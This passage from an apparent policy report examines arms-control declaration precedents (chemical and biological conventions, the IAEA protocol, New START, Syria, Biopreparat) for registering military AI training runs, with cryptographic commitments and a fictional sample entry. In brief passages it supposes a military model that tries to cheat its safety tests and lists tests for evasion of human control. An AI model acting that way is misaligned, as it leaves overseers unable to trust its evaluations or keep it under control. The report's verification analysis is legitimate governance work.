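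Oddly, whether a military site had to report depended partly on who ran it. A private company that ran an army ammunition plant counted as an operator and a person, so it had to report if the plant met the other tests. A naval shipyard that the navy ran with its own employees did not have to report, even if it used the same solvents in the same quantities.

The database did not indicate the omission. A reader who looked up a town with a military base might find entries for a furniture factory and a paint works but none for the base. The reader could not tell whether the base had released nothing, had fallen below the thresholds or had never been required to report. This problem affected the first seven years of data, from 1987 to 1993.

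President Clinton repaired it on 3 August 1993 with Executive Order 12856, which told federal agencies, including the military departments, to report as private plants did. Two further changes made the repair effective:

- **Industry test:** Federal sites had to report whatever industry they belonged to. Without this change most military bases would have escaped, because a base is not a manufacturing plant.
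- **Contractors:** Agencies had to write into future contracts that the contractor would supply the information the agency needed for its own report.

The change to the industry test is an important precedent for AI rules. Anyone who extends a law written for companies to the government has to check every other test in it. For example, naming federal agencies in the FRONTIER Act's definition of a developer would not be enough, because the act's revenue tests would still keep them in the lowest tier.

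The first federal reports covered 1994, and the Environmental Protection Agency published them in 1996 alongside those from industry. By weight, federal sites added only a small amount to the national total, but until then people could only guess whether the missing part was large or small. The figures mattered more locally, because people living near an arsenal care about its pollution rather than its share of the national total. The reports also gave agencies a baseline for the order's goal of halving their toxic releases by the end of 1999.

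The order kept a narrow exemption for national security. The head of an agency had to ask the president, who could exempt a particular site for up to a year at a time. The president then had to notify Congress within 30 days and give reasons, under a procedure the order borrowed from the law on hazardous-waste sites. These requirements would have made it hard for an official to use the exemption to hide a routine embarrassment.

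The repair remained weak because Congress never wrote it into the statute that requires private factories to report. Federal sites' duty to report has always rested on presidential orders, which a later president can revoke. Clinton replaced his original order in 2000 with one that kept the duty, and later presidents replaced that one in turn. Federal sites were still filing reports in the early 2020s, but the orders gave outsiders no right to sue an agency that failed to report.

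The same could happen to an international registry. If a government promised that its defence ministry would report but passed no law requiring it, the entries could stop after an election.

### Military greenhouse-gas emissions

People often say that the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 exempted the world's armed forces from reporting their emissions, and that the Paris Agreement of 2015 made such reports voluntary. Neither statement is quite right. The decision that governments adopted with the protocol kept two narrower categories out of national totals:

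- **International bunker fuel:** This is fuel sold to ships and aircraft for international journeys. The rule applies to civilian transport as well, and most of the fuel concerned is civilian.
- **Multilateral operations:** These are military operations carried out under the UN Charter, such as a peacekeeping mission with a Security Council mandate.

Under a decision adopted at Kyoto, countries were to leave emissions from international ship and aircraft fuel, and from multilateral operations under the UN Charter, out of their national totals and report them separately. Kyoto's targets applied to those totals, so this did free some military emissions from any limit. But the decision required emissions from other operations to be counted in the total of one or more of the countries taking part, and it did not exclude emissions from heating barracks, fuelling tanks on exercise or domestic military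 flights.

The Pentagon worried that limits on emissions would restrict its operations and asked for exclusions, so US negotiators pressed for the two provisions. The United States then never ratified the protocol, so the targets did not bind it.

The larger practical problem is that outsiders often can't see the military's share of emissions. The standard reporting tables put military fuel under "other", along with anything else that doesn't fit elsewhere. The rules also let a country combine figures to protect confidential military information. If a government merges army diesel with civilian diesel, the national total includes the army's emissions, but outsiders can't separate them.

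National fuel statistics make it difficult to leave emissions out entirely. A country can calculate how much fuel it burned from production, imports, exports and changes in stocks, without knowing who burned it. A litre of diesel emits about 2.7 kg of carbon dioxide whether it is burned in a tank or a tractor. If an army burns a million litres at home and files no report, the 2,700 tonnes will still appear in an estimate based on the country's fuel supply.

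Chip sales would give a registry a much looser check, because they do not show how much of the chips' computing went into training. The number of chips in a country sets an upper limit on the training done there, but a large country's limit would be far above any figure it was likely to declare.

The Paris Agreement changed the reporting system but kept these features. Nearly all countries, including developing ones, must now report regularly, and the first reports under the new rules were due by the end of 2024. Countries still report emissions from bunker fuel and multilateral operations outside their national totals, and they may still combine figures to protect military secrets. A separate and complete account of military emissions remains, in effect, voluntary, and only a few countries publish anything close to one.

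Whole countries can also drop out. The United States missed the April 2025 deadline for its annual inventory and left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. Because the United States is the world's biggest military spender, this matters more than the treatment of bunker fuel.

The best-known estimate of the military's share of global greenhouse gas emissions, 5.5%, comes from Stuart Parkinson and Linsey Cottrell's *Estimating the Military's Global Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2022), published by two campaigning research groups, Scientists for Global Responsibility and the Conflict and Environment Observatory. They multiplied the number of active troops in each region by an estimate of emissions from bases per person. They then scaled the result up to include aircraft, ships and vehicles, and again to include the companies that make weapons and supplies.

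The result was 2,750 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, or 5.5% of the world total, with a range of 1,600 to 3,500 million tonnes, or 3.3% to 7.0%. This range depends on how well data from a few Western forces, mainly the American, British and German ones, represent other militaries. An Indian soldier may have a very different footprint from an American one. The estimate also leaves out the effects of fighting, such as burning oil depots and the rebuilding of cities.

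The 5.5% figure includes emissions that countries already report. Direct military operations account for only about 1% of world emissions in the same estimate, and most of the rest of the 5.5% comes from suppliers. Emissions from a missile factory's electricity and steel, for example, already appear in some country's inventory under power stations and industry. The unreported share must therefore be well below 5.5%, but nobody knows by how much because the countries that could say have not published the figures.

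Military training runs missing from a registry would be even harder to estimate. Parkinson and Cottrell could multiply troop numbers by emissions per person because every army heats buildings and burns fuel. Armies do not train AI models in proportion to their size, and most probably train no large ones. If governments declared nothing, researchers could not estimate the number of missing runs by extrapolating from a few open countries.

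### How the exemptions compare

The table shows who decided what to leave out, whether that decision had to be announced, and whether anyone could work out how much was missing.

| System | Who decided | Was there a duty to announce it? | Could anyone measure the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards, paragraph 14 | The state, with the IAEA agreeing only to timing and procedure | Yes, to the IAEA in advance | The IAEA could, from the total the state must report |
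| US exclusion in the Additional Protocol | The United States alone | Not to the IAEA | No |
| Toxics register, 1987–93 | Congress, through a definition | No | No |
| Toxics register under the 1993 order | The president, one site at a time | Yes, to Congress within 30 days | In part: Congress would know of the exempt sites but not their releases |
| UN climate reports | Governments jointly for the excluded categories; each government for merged figures | Excluded categories have their own lines | In part, from fuel statistics and outside estimates |

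No outside body in any of these systems judged whether a state's security claim was justified. The IAEA comes closest, but its agreement does not cover the military activity itself. A registry whose staff would rule on whether a training run was a defence matter would therefore be attempting something that even nuclear inspectors cannot do.

Announcement looks more achievable, and it seems to have made the most difference. South Korea's programme is under discussion in Vienna because its government had to announce it. By contrast, users of the toxics register could not see for seven years that the federal sites were missing, or judge whether they mattered, although the omission was probably modest by weight and took only one presidential order to repair.

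The submarine case offers limited reassurance because the submarines were never secret. Governments announced them at summits, parliaments argued about the cost and shipyards advertised for welders, so telling the IAEA about them revealed almost nothing. A defence ministry that wants to hide a training run would give away much more by declaring it in advance, because the run's existence may itself be secret. Such a ministry would be more likely to ask for something like the American exclusion, which leaves outsiders with the least information.

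Governments might be more willing to report a yearly total than to give advance notice of each run. Under paragraph 14, a state reports how much material is outside safeguards without describing what it is used for. A registry could likewise ask, after each year ended, for the total computing used in exempt training without asking what the training was for. But if a government reported zero for five years and then 6 × 10^26 FLOP, rivals would learn that a programme had begun, and some governments would refuse to report for that reason.

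## Have states declared military activities when treaties required it?

States have declared a great deal of military activity when treaties required it, and some have lied on a large scale. The United States and Russia told each other the location of every long-range nuclear missile they had, and eight countries handed over inventories of their chemical weapons. But the Soviet Union ran the largest known biological weapons programme while it was a party to the treaty that banned it, and Syria kept chemical weapons for more than a decade after promising to declare them all.

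### What chemical declarations contain

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has no national-security exemption from its duty to declare. OPCW's *Article III* requires a state to tell the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspection body, within 30 days of joining whether it has any chemical weapons in "any place under its jurisdiction or control". A state that has some must give their precise location and quantity. OPCW's *A. Declarations* requires the name and coordinates of every store, a site diagram with the bunkers marked, and an inventory that includes even empty munitions.

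States have declared much more about their chemical weapons than McKernon and colleagues thought safe to record about a computing centre. Governments presumably accepted the risk because they had agreed to destroy the weapons anyway, and because the OPCW keeps most of the details confidential.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states must declare every plant that has made chemical weapons since 1946, as well as laboratories and test ranges built mainly to develop them. They may leave out weapons that they buried before 1977 and never dug up, or dumped at sea before 1985.

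Armies may still make small amounts of nerve agent for protective work, such as testing gas masks. A state can have no more than one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals, and most of its production must take place at a single small facility with reaction vessels of at most 100 litres. Each year the state reports what the facility made the year before, and at least 90 days before the next year begins, it declares what it plans to make. OPCW inspectors visit the facility to check. The American facility is on an army site at Edgewood, Maryland. This arrangement may be the best precedent for declaring a military training run, because the work is lawful, partly secret and declared in advance.

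Eight states have declared chemical weapons stocks, totalling about 72,300 tonnes. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 28,000. The OPCW verified the destruction of the last declared weapons in July 2023.

Checking the weapons a state has declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention is easier than establishing that it has declared them all. Albania found a forgotten stock in a bunker and declared it in 2003, years after joining. Libya declared its weapons in 2004, but the government that replaced Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 found more and declared those too. In 2018 Britain concluded that Russia had poisoned a former spy in Salisbury with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Russia had never declared. Russia denies this. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member state, but none is known to have done so.

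### How the United States reports for its own laboratories

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which drafted the 2024 rule on AI training runs, also collects chemical reports from American companies. According to its *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations (CWCR)*, the chemical rules apply to all persons and facilities in the country except those of the Defense Department, the Energy Department and any other agency that gives notice that it wants to be excluded.

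The excluded sites do not escape the treaty, because the treaty's duty falls on the United States as a whole. Their departments gather the information instead, so there are two routes:

- **Private plant:** company → Commerce Department → State Department → OPCW
- **Defence or energy site:** the department responsible → State Department → OPCW

The State Department is the national authority and works with an interagency group that includes the Commerce, Defense and Energy Departments. Staff at a weapons laboratory can therefore report secret work to officials who already have clearance, and the Commerce Department does not have to give orders to the Defense Department.

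The rules are also clear about contractors, unlike the 2024 AI rule. A site that an agency owns counts as a government facility even if a contractor operates it, so Lawrence Livermore, which houses the El Capitan supercomputer, would report through the Energy Department. If the agency leases the site to a company that can "independently decide" what to use it for, the site counts as private. This distinction would soon matter for AI, because in 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge, for private data centres. A company training a model in a private data centre at Oak Ridge would report through the Commerce Department, while training runs on the Frontier supercomputer, also at Oak Ridge, would be reported through the Energy Department.

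This arrangement would also work if the government nationalised a company on day 45 of a 90-day training run. The job of collecting the information would move from Commerce to another department, but the United States would still have to declare the run.

Drafters who copied only the Commerce half, with its exclusions, would get a much worse result, because their rule would cover companies but not the Pentagon. American AI laws now do roughly the same.

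A duty to declare does not guarantee that others can check the declaration. The 1998 act that put the Chemical Weapons Convention into American law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, though the convention gives states no such right. The act also bars inspectors' samples from leaving the country for analysis.

### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. According to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), it joined under Russian and American pressure, to avoid airstrikes by the United States and its allies. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. According to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), all the declared chemicals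 that left the country in 2014 have been destroyed, and inspectors have verified the destruction of all 27 facilities.

The declaration achieved a lot, but it was badly incomplete. Early samples from a military research centre contained traces of nerve-agent chemicals that Syria had not declared there. President Bashar al-Assad's government amended the declaration at least 17 times, often after inspectors confronted it with evidence. It also kept using chemical weapons. OPCW investigators held the Syrian air force responsible for chemical attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017.

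In 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the chemical weapons used at Ltamenah, and to resolve every other open question about its declaration. Syria did neither, and in 2021 the OPCW's members suspended its voting rights. In a statement published as *Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2025), the OPCW's director-general later spoke of "11 years of obstruction".

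The inspectors knew almost from the start that the list was wrong, but they could not find most of what was missing until Assad fell in December 2024. Their May 2026 report gives an idea of the size of the gap:

- **Open questions:** The OPCW had raised 26 issues about the declaration since 2014, and 19 remained open. They involved potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions.
- **Places:** Syria had declared 26 locations. The OPCW had information that more than 100 others may have been involved.
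- **Visits:** Its teams had visited more than 20 locations since March 2025, and at least four of those visited might have to be declared.

The 100 sites are only suspected, and many may turn out to have no link to chemical weapons. But inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets that month at several high-priority sites. Sampson (2026), in *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition*, reports that some of the bombs were of the type used in the 2017 attacks.

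Syria's new government amended the declaration in June, adding a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, some empty munitions and two storage sites, the UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under their supervision since 2014. The OPCW had restored Syria's voting rights in July (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026).

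By mid-October Syria had handed over about 100,000 documents on the deposed regime's chemical programme, according to the state news agency (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*). In late November the agency announced that a first chemical missile had been destroyed under OPCW verification (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*).

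Even a willing government can struggle to declare everything. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after someone reported them to the OPCW, and in May the Syrian army was still investigating. A state could declare its own training runs more easily if it had kept good records from the start, but a new government might inherit a secret programme without knowing which agency ran it.

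### Biological weapons and the yearly forms

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but provides no inspectors. Since 1987 its members have been expected to file yearly forms called confidence-building measures. On one form, a state describes its national biodefence programme, including its aims, funding, main laboratories and the share of the money that goes to outside contractors. On another, it describes any offensive or defensive programme it has had since 1946.

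A registry could borrow most of those headings for military AI, but the forms have much less force than a chemical declaration. Review conferences have only "urged" or "called upon" members to file them. Daniel Feakes, who heads the convention's support unit, told members in August 2025 that the forms are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification" (United Nations, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group*, 2025).

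Participation is nevertheless rising. States filed 106 sets of forms in 2023, according to CBW Events (2025), a service that reports on the negotiations. They filed a record 113 in 2024, when about 60% of the convention's 187 members took part. By mid-August 2025 they had filed another 102, 14 more than at the same point a year earlier. Membership had grown to 189 by then, according to a second bulletin from CBW Events (2025). Thirty-five members had never filed, down from 62 in 2020.

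A filed form may also be incomplete or wrong. *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, lists doubts about completeness and accuracy among the system's main weaknesses, along with a lack of analysis. About 65% of the forms filed by August 2025 were closed to the public. Other governments can read them, but when Feakes's unit polled about 60 officials who work on the forms, only 7% said they regularly looked at other countries' submissions, and 29% said they never did. The sample was small and not fully representative.

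Feakes also said that in many countries, the official who fills in the forms has no legal power to demand information from other parts of the government. A national authority for AI could easily have the same problem with its defence ministry. It would need that legal power before it filed its first declaration. Otherwise, it could report only what the military chose to tell it.

### The Soviet programme

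The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and was one of the three governments that kept its official text. Around the time the treaty took effect, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret work on biological weapons. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme, on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

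In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a leak but could not prove it, and the Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the right to visit the plant. From 1987 the Soviet Union filed the convention's new yearly forms but did not mention its offensive programme in them.

Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was mainly from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, and Russia's declaration that year acknowledged offensive work from 1946 until March 1992. Western specialists considered the account very incomplete, and Russian officials later retreated from parts of it. Russia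 agreed to mutual visits with Britain and the United States, but the visits ended within a few years.

Biopreparat suggests that a government could hide a military AI project from a registry whether firms or states do the reporting. It could set up a front company that files plausible reports about civilian models, or leave the project out of its own declaration.

Negotiators spent much of the 1990s on a binding protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001. A new working group has discussed verification, among other subjects, since 2023. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), its members had agreed on about 90% of a draft report by August 2026. The United States was still raising questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification, and Russia and Iran had objected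 to other parts. The group's last session was due to open on 7 December.

### Declaring nuclear research

A training run is a kind of research and development, and the IAEA's Additional Protocol has a rule for declaring nuclear research and development. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force. The agency's members wrote it in the 1990s, after inspectors in Iraq found a secret weapons programme, partly housed in buildings near ones they had visited for years.

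Article 2 of the standard text treats the state's own research differently from private research. Its duties for both kinds of research concern work on the nuclear fuel cycle that does not use nuclear material, since other rules cover the material itself.

| | Research linked to the state | Private research |
|---|---|---|
| Which work | Anything the state funds, specifically authorises, controls or has others do on its behalf | Only enrichment, reprocessing and the treatment of certain wastes |
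| Where | Anywhere in the world | Inside the country |
| Strength of the duty | The state must declare it | The state must make "every reasonable effort" to declare it |

The difference makes legal sense. A government can order its own laboratories to answer and can hardly claim not to know about work it pays for. But it may not know what a private laboratory is doing or have the power to ask.

A registry treaty with the same wording would cover nearly every government training run. The word "funds" alone would cover a run under a defence contract and a university run on a public supercomputer, such as the run that produced Apertus. But the treaty's drafters would need to make the part on private runs much stronger, because companies carry out the largest runs.

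States must also describe their general plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years, including planned research, and most updates are due every May. Defence ministries might accept disclosing a broad plan more readily than giving notice of a particular run. The protocol exempts "theoretical or basic scientific research". A registry would have to avoid this exemption, because a government could describe almost any early training run that way.

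At least one state has disclosed secret nuclear work in connection with its required declarations. South Korea's protocol with the IAEA took effect in February 2004. That August, in connection with its first declarations, the government told the agency that scientists at a state institute had secretly enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium four years earlier. It said they had acted without its knowledge. The IAEA had already been asking to visit related laboratories, so the duty to declare may not fully explain the disclosure. But a government that must declare all its research has a reason to find out what its scientists have been doing.

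The protocol works less well against a determined government. States choose whether to join, and Iran, which had applied it provisionally, stopped in February 2021. The research clauses also do not cover bomb design work that involves no nuclear material. The United States also has the national-security exclusion described earlier.

### New START and the counting of missiles

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in February 2011, dealt with nothing but military forces. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on long-range missiles and bombers, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not deployed. Three arrangements kept the figures up to date:

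- **Data exchange:** Twice a year each side gave the other the numbers, types and locations of its missiles, launchers and bombers. Every missile and bomber had its own identification number.
- **Notifications:** Each side reported changes as they happened, often within five days, such as a missile leaving a factory or a bomber moving to another base. The two sent more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023, or between five and six a day.
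- **Inspections:** Each side could make up to 18 short-notice visits a year, and together they made 328.

When inspectors visited a missile base, the hosts first told them how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose a missile, and the hosts opened its front section, keeping the warheads covered so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

Checking one missile at a time may sound feeble, but the numbers add up. Suppose a tenth of the missiles carry more warheads than declared. A single random check has a 10% chance of finding one, and ten independent checks have a chance of:

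1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

A cheat would therefore face about a 65% risk of exposure each year, and nearly 90% over two years. This calculation applies only to missiles on the list. To find undeclared ones, each side relied mainly on its own satellites, which the other had promised not to interfere with. A missile silo or a submarine takes years to build and is hard to hide from a satellite.

Russia and the United States last exchanged figures in September 2022, when Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads and the United States 1,420. Those numbers were probably close to the truth, partly because the two governments had agreed to declare only what they could check. But they left out warheads in storage and all shorter-range nuclear weapons. American officials believed Russia had between one and two thousand of the shorter-range weapons.

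New START's system of declarations and inspections broke down before the treaty ended. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to restart them in August 2022. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, blaming American support for Ukraine, and the United States then withheld most of its own data in return. The State Department had already reported that it could no longer confirm that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2022. Two or three years without inspections were enough to weaken confidence in a count that had been reliable for a decade.

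New START expired on 5 February 2026. The United States and Russia had used its only permitted extension in 2021. The treaty no longer requires either country to exchange data, send notifications or admit inspectors.

### Do the same conditions hold for training runs?

Military declarations have been most reliable when other states could count and inspect the declared objects, and when each side stood to lose something by cheating. It also helped if the declared activity was legal. The table applies these conditions to the three arms treaties and to training runs.

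| Condition | New START | Chemical convention | Biological convention | Large training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others can count the objects | Yes | Mostly, once they know the site | Rarely; a small culture can be regrown | Chips partly; runs no |
| Inspectors can visit | Yes, until 2020 | Yes | No | No agreement exists |
| Each side has similar things to declare | Yes | For the United States and Russia | Not clearly | Perhaps for the United States and China |
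| The declared activity is legal | Yes | Yes, for declared stocks awaiting destruction | Only defensive work | Yes, unless the treaty bans it |

The hardware for a large training run could be counted, much as missiles are. A reportable 90-day run would need about 32,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw roughly 45 megawatts with cooling, so the building would be hard to overlook. But counting the chips, like checking sales records, would show only what a state could train.

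In principle, inspectors could visit a military data centre as they visit a missile base. American and Russian inspectors had been visiting each other's bases since 1988, so New START's negotiators could build on more than twenty years of practice. Nobody has comparable experience inspecting military computers, and examining one might reveal far more than counting the warheads under a cover.

**Reciprocity.** Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive rules on nuclear arms because each wanted the other's data and their forces were similar in size. In AI, the United States has far more computing power than China, so it would have more to declare. It might still think the exchange worthwhile, since China publishes less about its computers. Most other countries would have little to offer in return and would depend on what those two agreed. If either the United States or China stopped reporting,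 the other would probably stop too, as the United States did in 2023 after Russia suspended its participation in New START.

A registry that only recorded training runs would have an advantage over the chemical and biological treaties, because a government could declare a military run without admitting wrongdoing. The advantage disappears if the same treaty bans runs above a certain size, as several proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* would. A defence ministry that had secretly exceeded the limit would then have much the same reason to lie as Syria did. The chemical convention reduced this problem by letting states declare what they already had and destroy it over several years without punishment. An AI treaty could offer similar terms for models that states trained before joining.

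The fullest admissions of secret weapons programmes came from new governments that had less reason to protect the old one's secrets. Yeltsin's Russia admitted to the Soviet biological programme, Libya's new rulers declared Gaddafi's hidden shells, and Syria is now declaring Assad's. All of them had buildings, weapons or laboratories to find. A secret training run could leave much less behind, because an agency can delete the model and reuse the chips. A later government that wanted to declare the run might have only purchase orders, electricity bills and staff memories to work from.

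## How could a state declare a military training run, and could others check it?

A treaty could bring military training runs into a registry with one short clause. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligent AI, would require each party to report training runs "conducted by the Party or any entity within its jurisdiction". A state could comply with such a clause and still keep most of its secrets by reporting a few figures now and sealing the rest for later inspection. Other states could eventually check much of what it declared, but they would struggle to show that it had declared everything.

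### The draft treaty's Article IV

The ten words come from *Article IV* of a draft treaty on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "The Party" is the state itself, so the duty covers a ministry, an army or an intelligence agency, even if it trains on chips it rents abroad. "Any entity within its jurisdiction" covers companies, universities and contractor-operated laboratories. The treaty's agency could make exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities it considered safe, but the article does not mention defence.

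Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published a stricter version for MIRI that November. Both versions set the same limits:

| Size of run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, with monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

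The typical military adaptation worked out earlier falls in the reporting band, but a run of 10^26 FLOP would be 100 times the ban's threshold, so no state could lawfully declare one. A registry that only records runs would have to use the article's wording without its limits.

Before the run starts, the state must submit a report with all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. It must also give the agency's staff supervised access to the training data, with a log of who looked at what and safeguards against copying. If the state withholds access, the agency can refuse to allow the run. The agency can also ask for copies of the model during and after training, and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

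The website version is less strict than the one by Scher and colleagues. A state may go ahead if the agency neither answers nor asks for more time within 30 days, and the agency keeps reports confidential unless it finds a violation. Under the version by Scher and colleagues, inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the site and approve each reported run in writing, and both governments receive information about the run.

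A defence ministry could probably tolerate the FLOP estimate. It would object most to the copies of the model, since anyone who obtains one can use it or search it for weaknesses. The training data may be nearly as sensitive. If it includes intercepted messages, inspectors would learn whose messages the state had intercepted. States other than the two superpowers would find the approval rule especially hard to accept. An Indian defence laboratory, for example, would need a Chinese inspector's signature to adapt a model for India's army.

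Scher and colleagues expect some of these objections. Their draft allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sites that matter to national security. They concede that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, and that special terms for them could look unfair to other members. They also acknowledge that the political will for the full agreement does not exist.

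One of the earlier stages they sketch, which would involve no ban, is closer to what a registry needs. Each year, the United States and China would confidentially tell each other about their most consequential AI systems, including the systems' purpose, hardware and data centre locations, but not the models' parameters or algorithms. Each would also notify the other before a training run above an agreed size.

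### Five levels of disclosure

A state has many options between declaring nothing and granting the access that the MIRI draft would require. The table lists five levels, each adding to the one before.

| Level | What the state reports | What others learn | Secret most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yearly total of military training computing | Whether the effort is growing | That a programme exists |
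| 2 | Existence and size of each run | Whether any run passed the threshold | Roughly how capable the newest model may be |
| 3 | Dates and a coded site | Which runs shared a site, and how fast its computers are | The size of the military's largest computer |
| 4 | Safety-test results | Whether the model has dangerous abilities or evades control | What the model can do and where it fails |
| 5 | Inspection under managed access | Whether the building and chips match the declaration | The location, and anything else inspectors notice |

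A yearly total, as in the rule for submarine fuel, is the easiest of these for states to accept and the least useful. A total of 6 × 10^26 FLOP could mean two runs above the 10^26 threshold or sixty below it. A list of runs and their sizes would show which. Rivals could then roughly estimate what a military model can do by comparing it with commercial models trained with similar compute, though better data or methods could make the military model much more capable. A state worried about revealing this could report sizes in broad bands.

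A site code such as "M-2" hides the address but lets others see which runs used the same computers. They can then check that the state has not claimed more work for a site than its computers could do. They can also see the site grow from year to year, which the ministry may be less willing to reveal.

Safety-test results are awkward to declare because a dangerous ability in a civilian model may be the whole purpose of a military one. From a model's score for finding flaws in software, rivals could judge whether the ministry is likely to have a new way to attack their networks. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that a developer could prove that a run met agreed requirements without revealing the scores. They also see a use for such proofs after an alarming incident. If a military model tried to cheat its safety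 tests, other governments would want to know, but they might dismiss an unsupported warning as a trick to slow them down.

Inspectors under managed access could count chips and examine the wiring while the host kept other equipment covered, much as hosts do at nuclear and chemical sites. The inspectors would still learn the site's location, and some ministries would refuse inspections for that reason alone.

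A registry of runs needs at least the second level, because dates and a site code make an entry much easier to compare with the hardware. The state could disclose most of the remaining details later, if it committed to them in advance so that it could not alter them.

### A sample entry

Suppose that the defence ministry of Ardenia, a fictional country, trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Its entry might look like this:

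| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| State | Ardenia |
| Kind of run | Government training run, for defence |
| Responsible body | Ministry of Defence (name of unit sealed) |
| Model | General-purpose, trained from scratch |
| Size | 3 × 10^26 FLOP, to within 10% |
| Dates | First to third quarter of 2027 |
| Site | M-2 |
| Safety tests | Ministry tested for help with biological weapons, for cyber-attack and for evasion of human control (scores sealed) |
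| Facts withheld for national security | Location, number of chips, training data, test scores |
| Sealed record | A code of 64 characters, filed before the run and again after it |

The entry gives only quarters because exact dates would reveal the size of the computer. Suppose the ministry actually used 40,000 H100-equivalents at 40% of peak from 1 February to 5 September, or 217 days:

40,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × (217 × 86,400) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

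Anyone who knew the run's size and exact dates could use the formula to calculate that it used 40,000 chips. Those chips and their cooling would draw about 56 megawatts, so an analyst could search satellite pictures for a site with a power supply of that size. If Ardenia gave only the months, the same calculation would yield between 36,000 and 47,000 chips, which is hardly any protection. If it gave only the quarters, the range would widen to between 32,000 and 93,000.

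The blurred dates would no longer matter if Ardenia also had to declare its military chips, as the MIRI draft would require. Ardenia could keep the address secret whether or not it had to declare the chips.

### Sealing the rest with a cryptographic commitment

The last line of Ardenia's entry is a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the contents of a document now so that the state can reveal it later and show that nobody has altered it. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes how to use commitments in arms control, with North Korea as the motivating case. The United States wanted a full list of North Korea's nuclear sites at the start of any deal, and North Korea feared that the list would become a list of targets if the talks collapsed.

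Ardenia could apply their method to its military data centres as follows:

1. It writes a record for each site, with the location, the chips and the training runs.
2. It adds two long random numbers to each record. It makes one itself and keeps it secret, so that nobody can discover the contents by trying every likely answer. An outside party supplies the other, which proves that Ardenia made the code after receiving that number.
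3. It puts each record through a hash function, a public recipe that turns a document of any length into a short code. If one digit of the record changes, the code changes completely. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to the record, or to write a second record with the same code.
4. It joins the codes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until only one code is left.
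5. It gives this top code to the registry.
6. To reveal one site later, it hands over that site's record and the few neighbouring codes that others need to recompute the top code. If they get the same top code, the record was part of the original declaration. They learn nothing about the other sites.

A sealed record can contain another sealed record. In the North Korean example, the outer record gives the site's type and coordinates, and an inner record gives the number of warheads and missiles there, which the state could reveal just before an inspection. Ardenia could likewise reveal its chip count years before its training data, or never reveal the data.

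The design also lets American analysts check whether a suspicious site is on the list. Philippe and colleagues divide the map of North Korea into 151,200 grid points, roughly a mile apart, and give each one a fixed place in the structure. North Korea seals a description of the site for each of the 100 to 200 points that have a relevant one, and a statement that nothing is there for each of the others. If analysts suspect a place, they name its grid point and North Korea opens the sealed entry. They can wait for the scheduled inspection if the site is on the list; otherwise, a special inspection follows. North Korea could not prepare both answers and choose later, because each point has only one place in the structure.

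A commitment would make a leak much more dangerous for Ardenia. Suppose a journalist discovers an undeclared military data centre in 2029. The ministry could say that the site had been in its confidential files all along, but if it had filed a commitment in 2027, it would have to open the entry for that grid point and let everybody see what it had recorded there. If the state files a new commitment every year that includes the previous one, it binds itself to its whole history of declarations.

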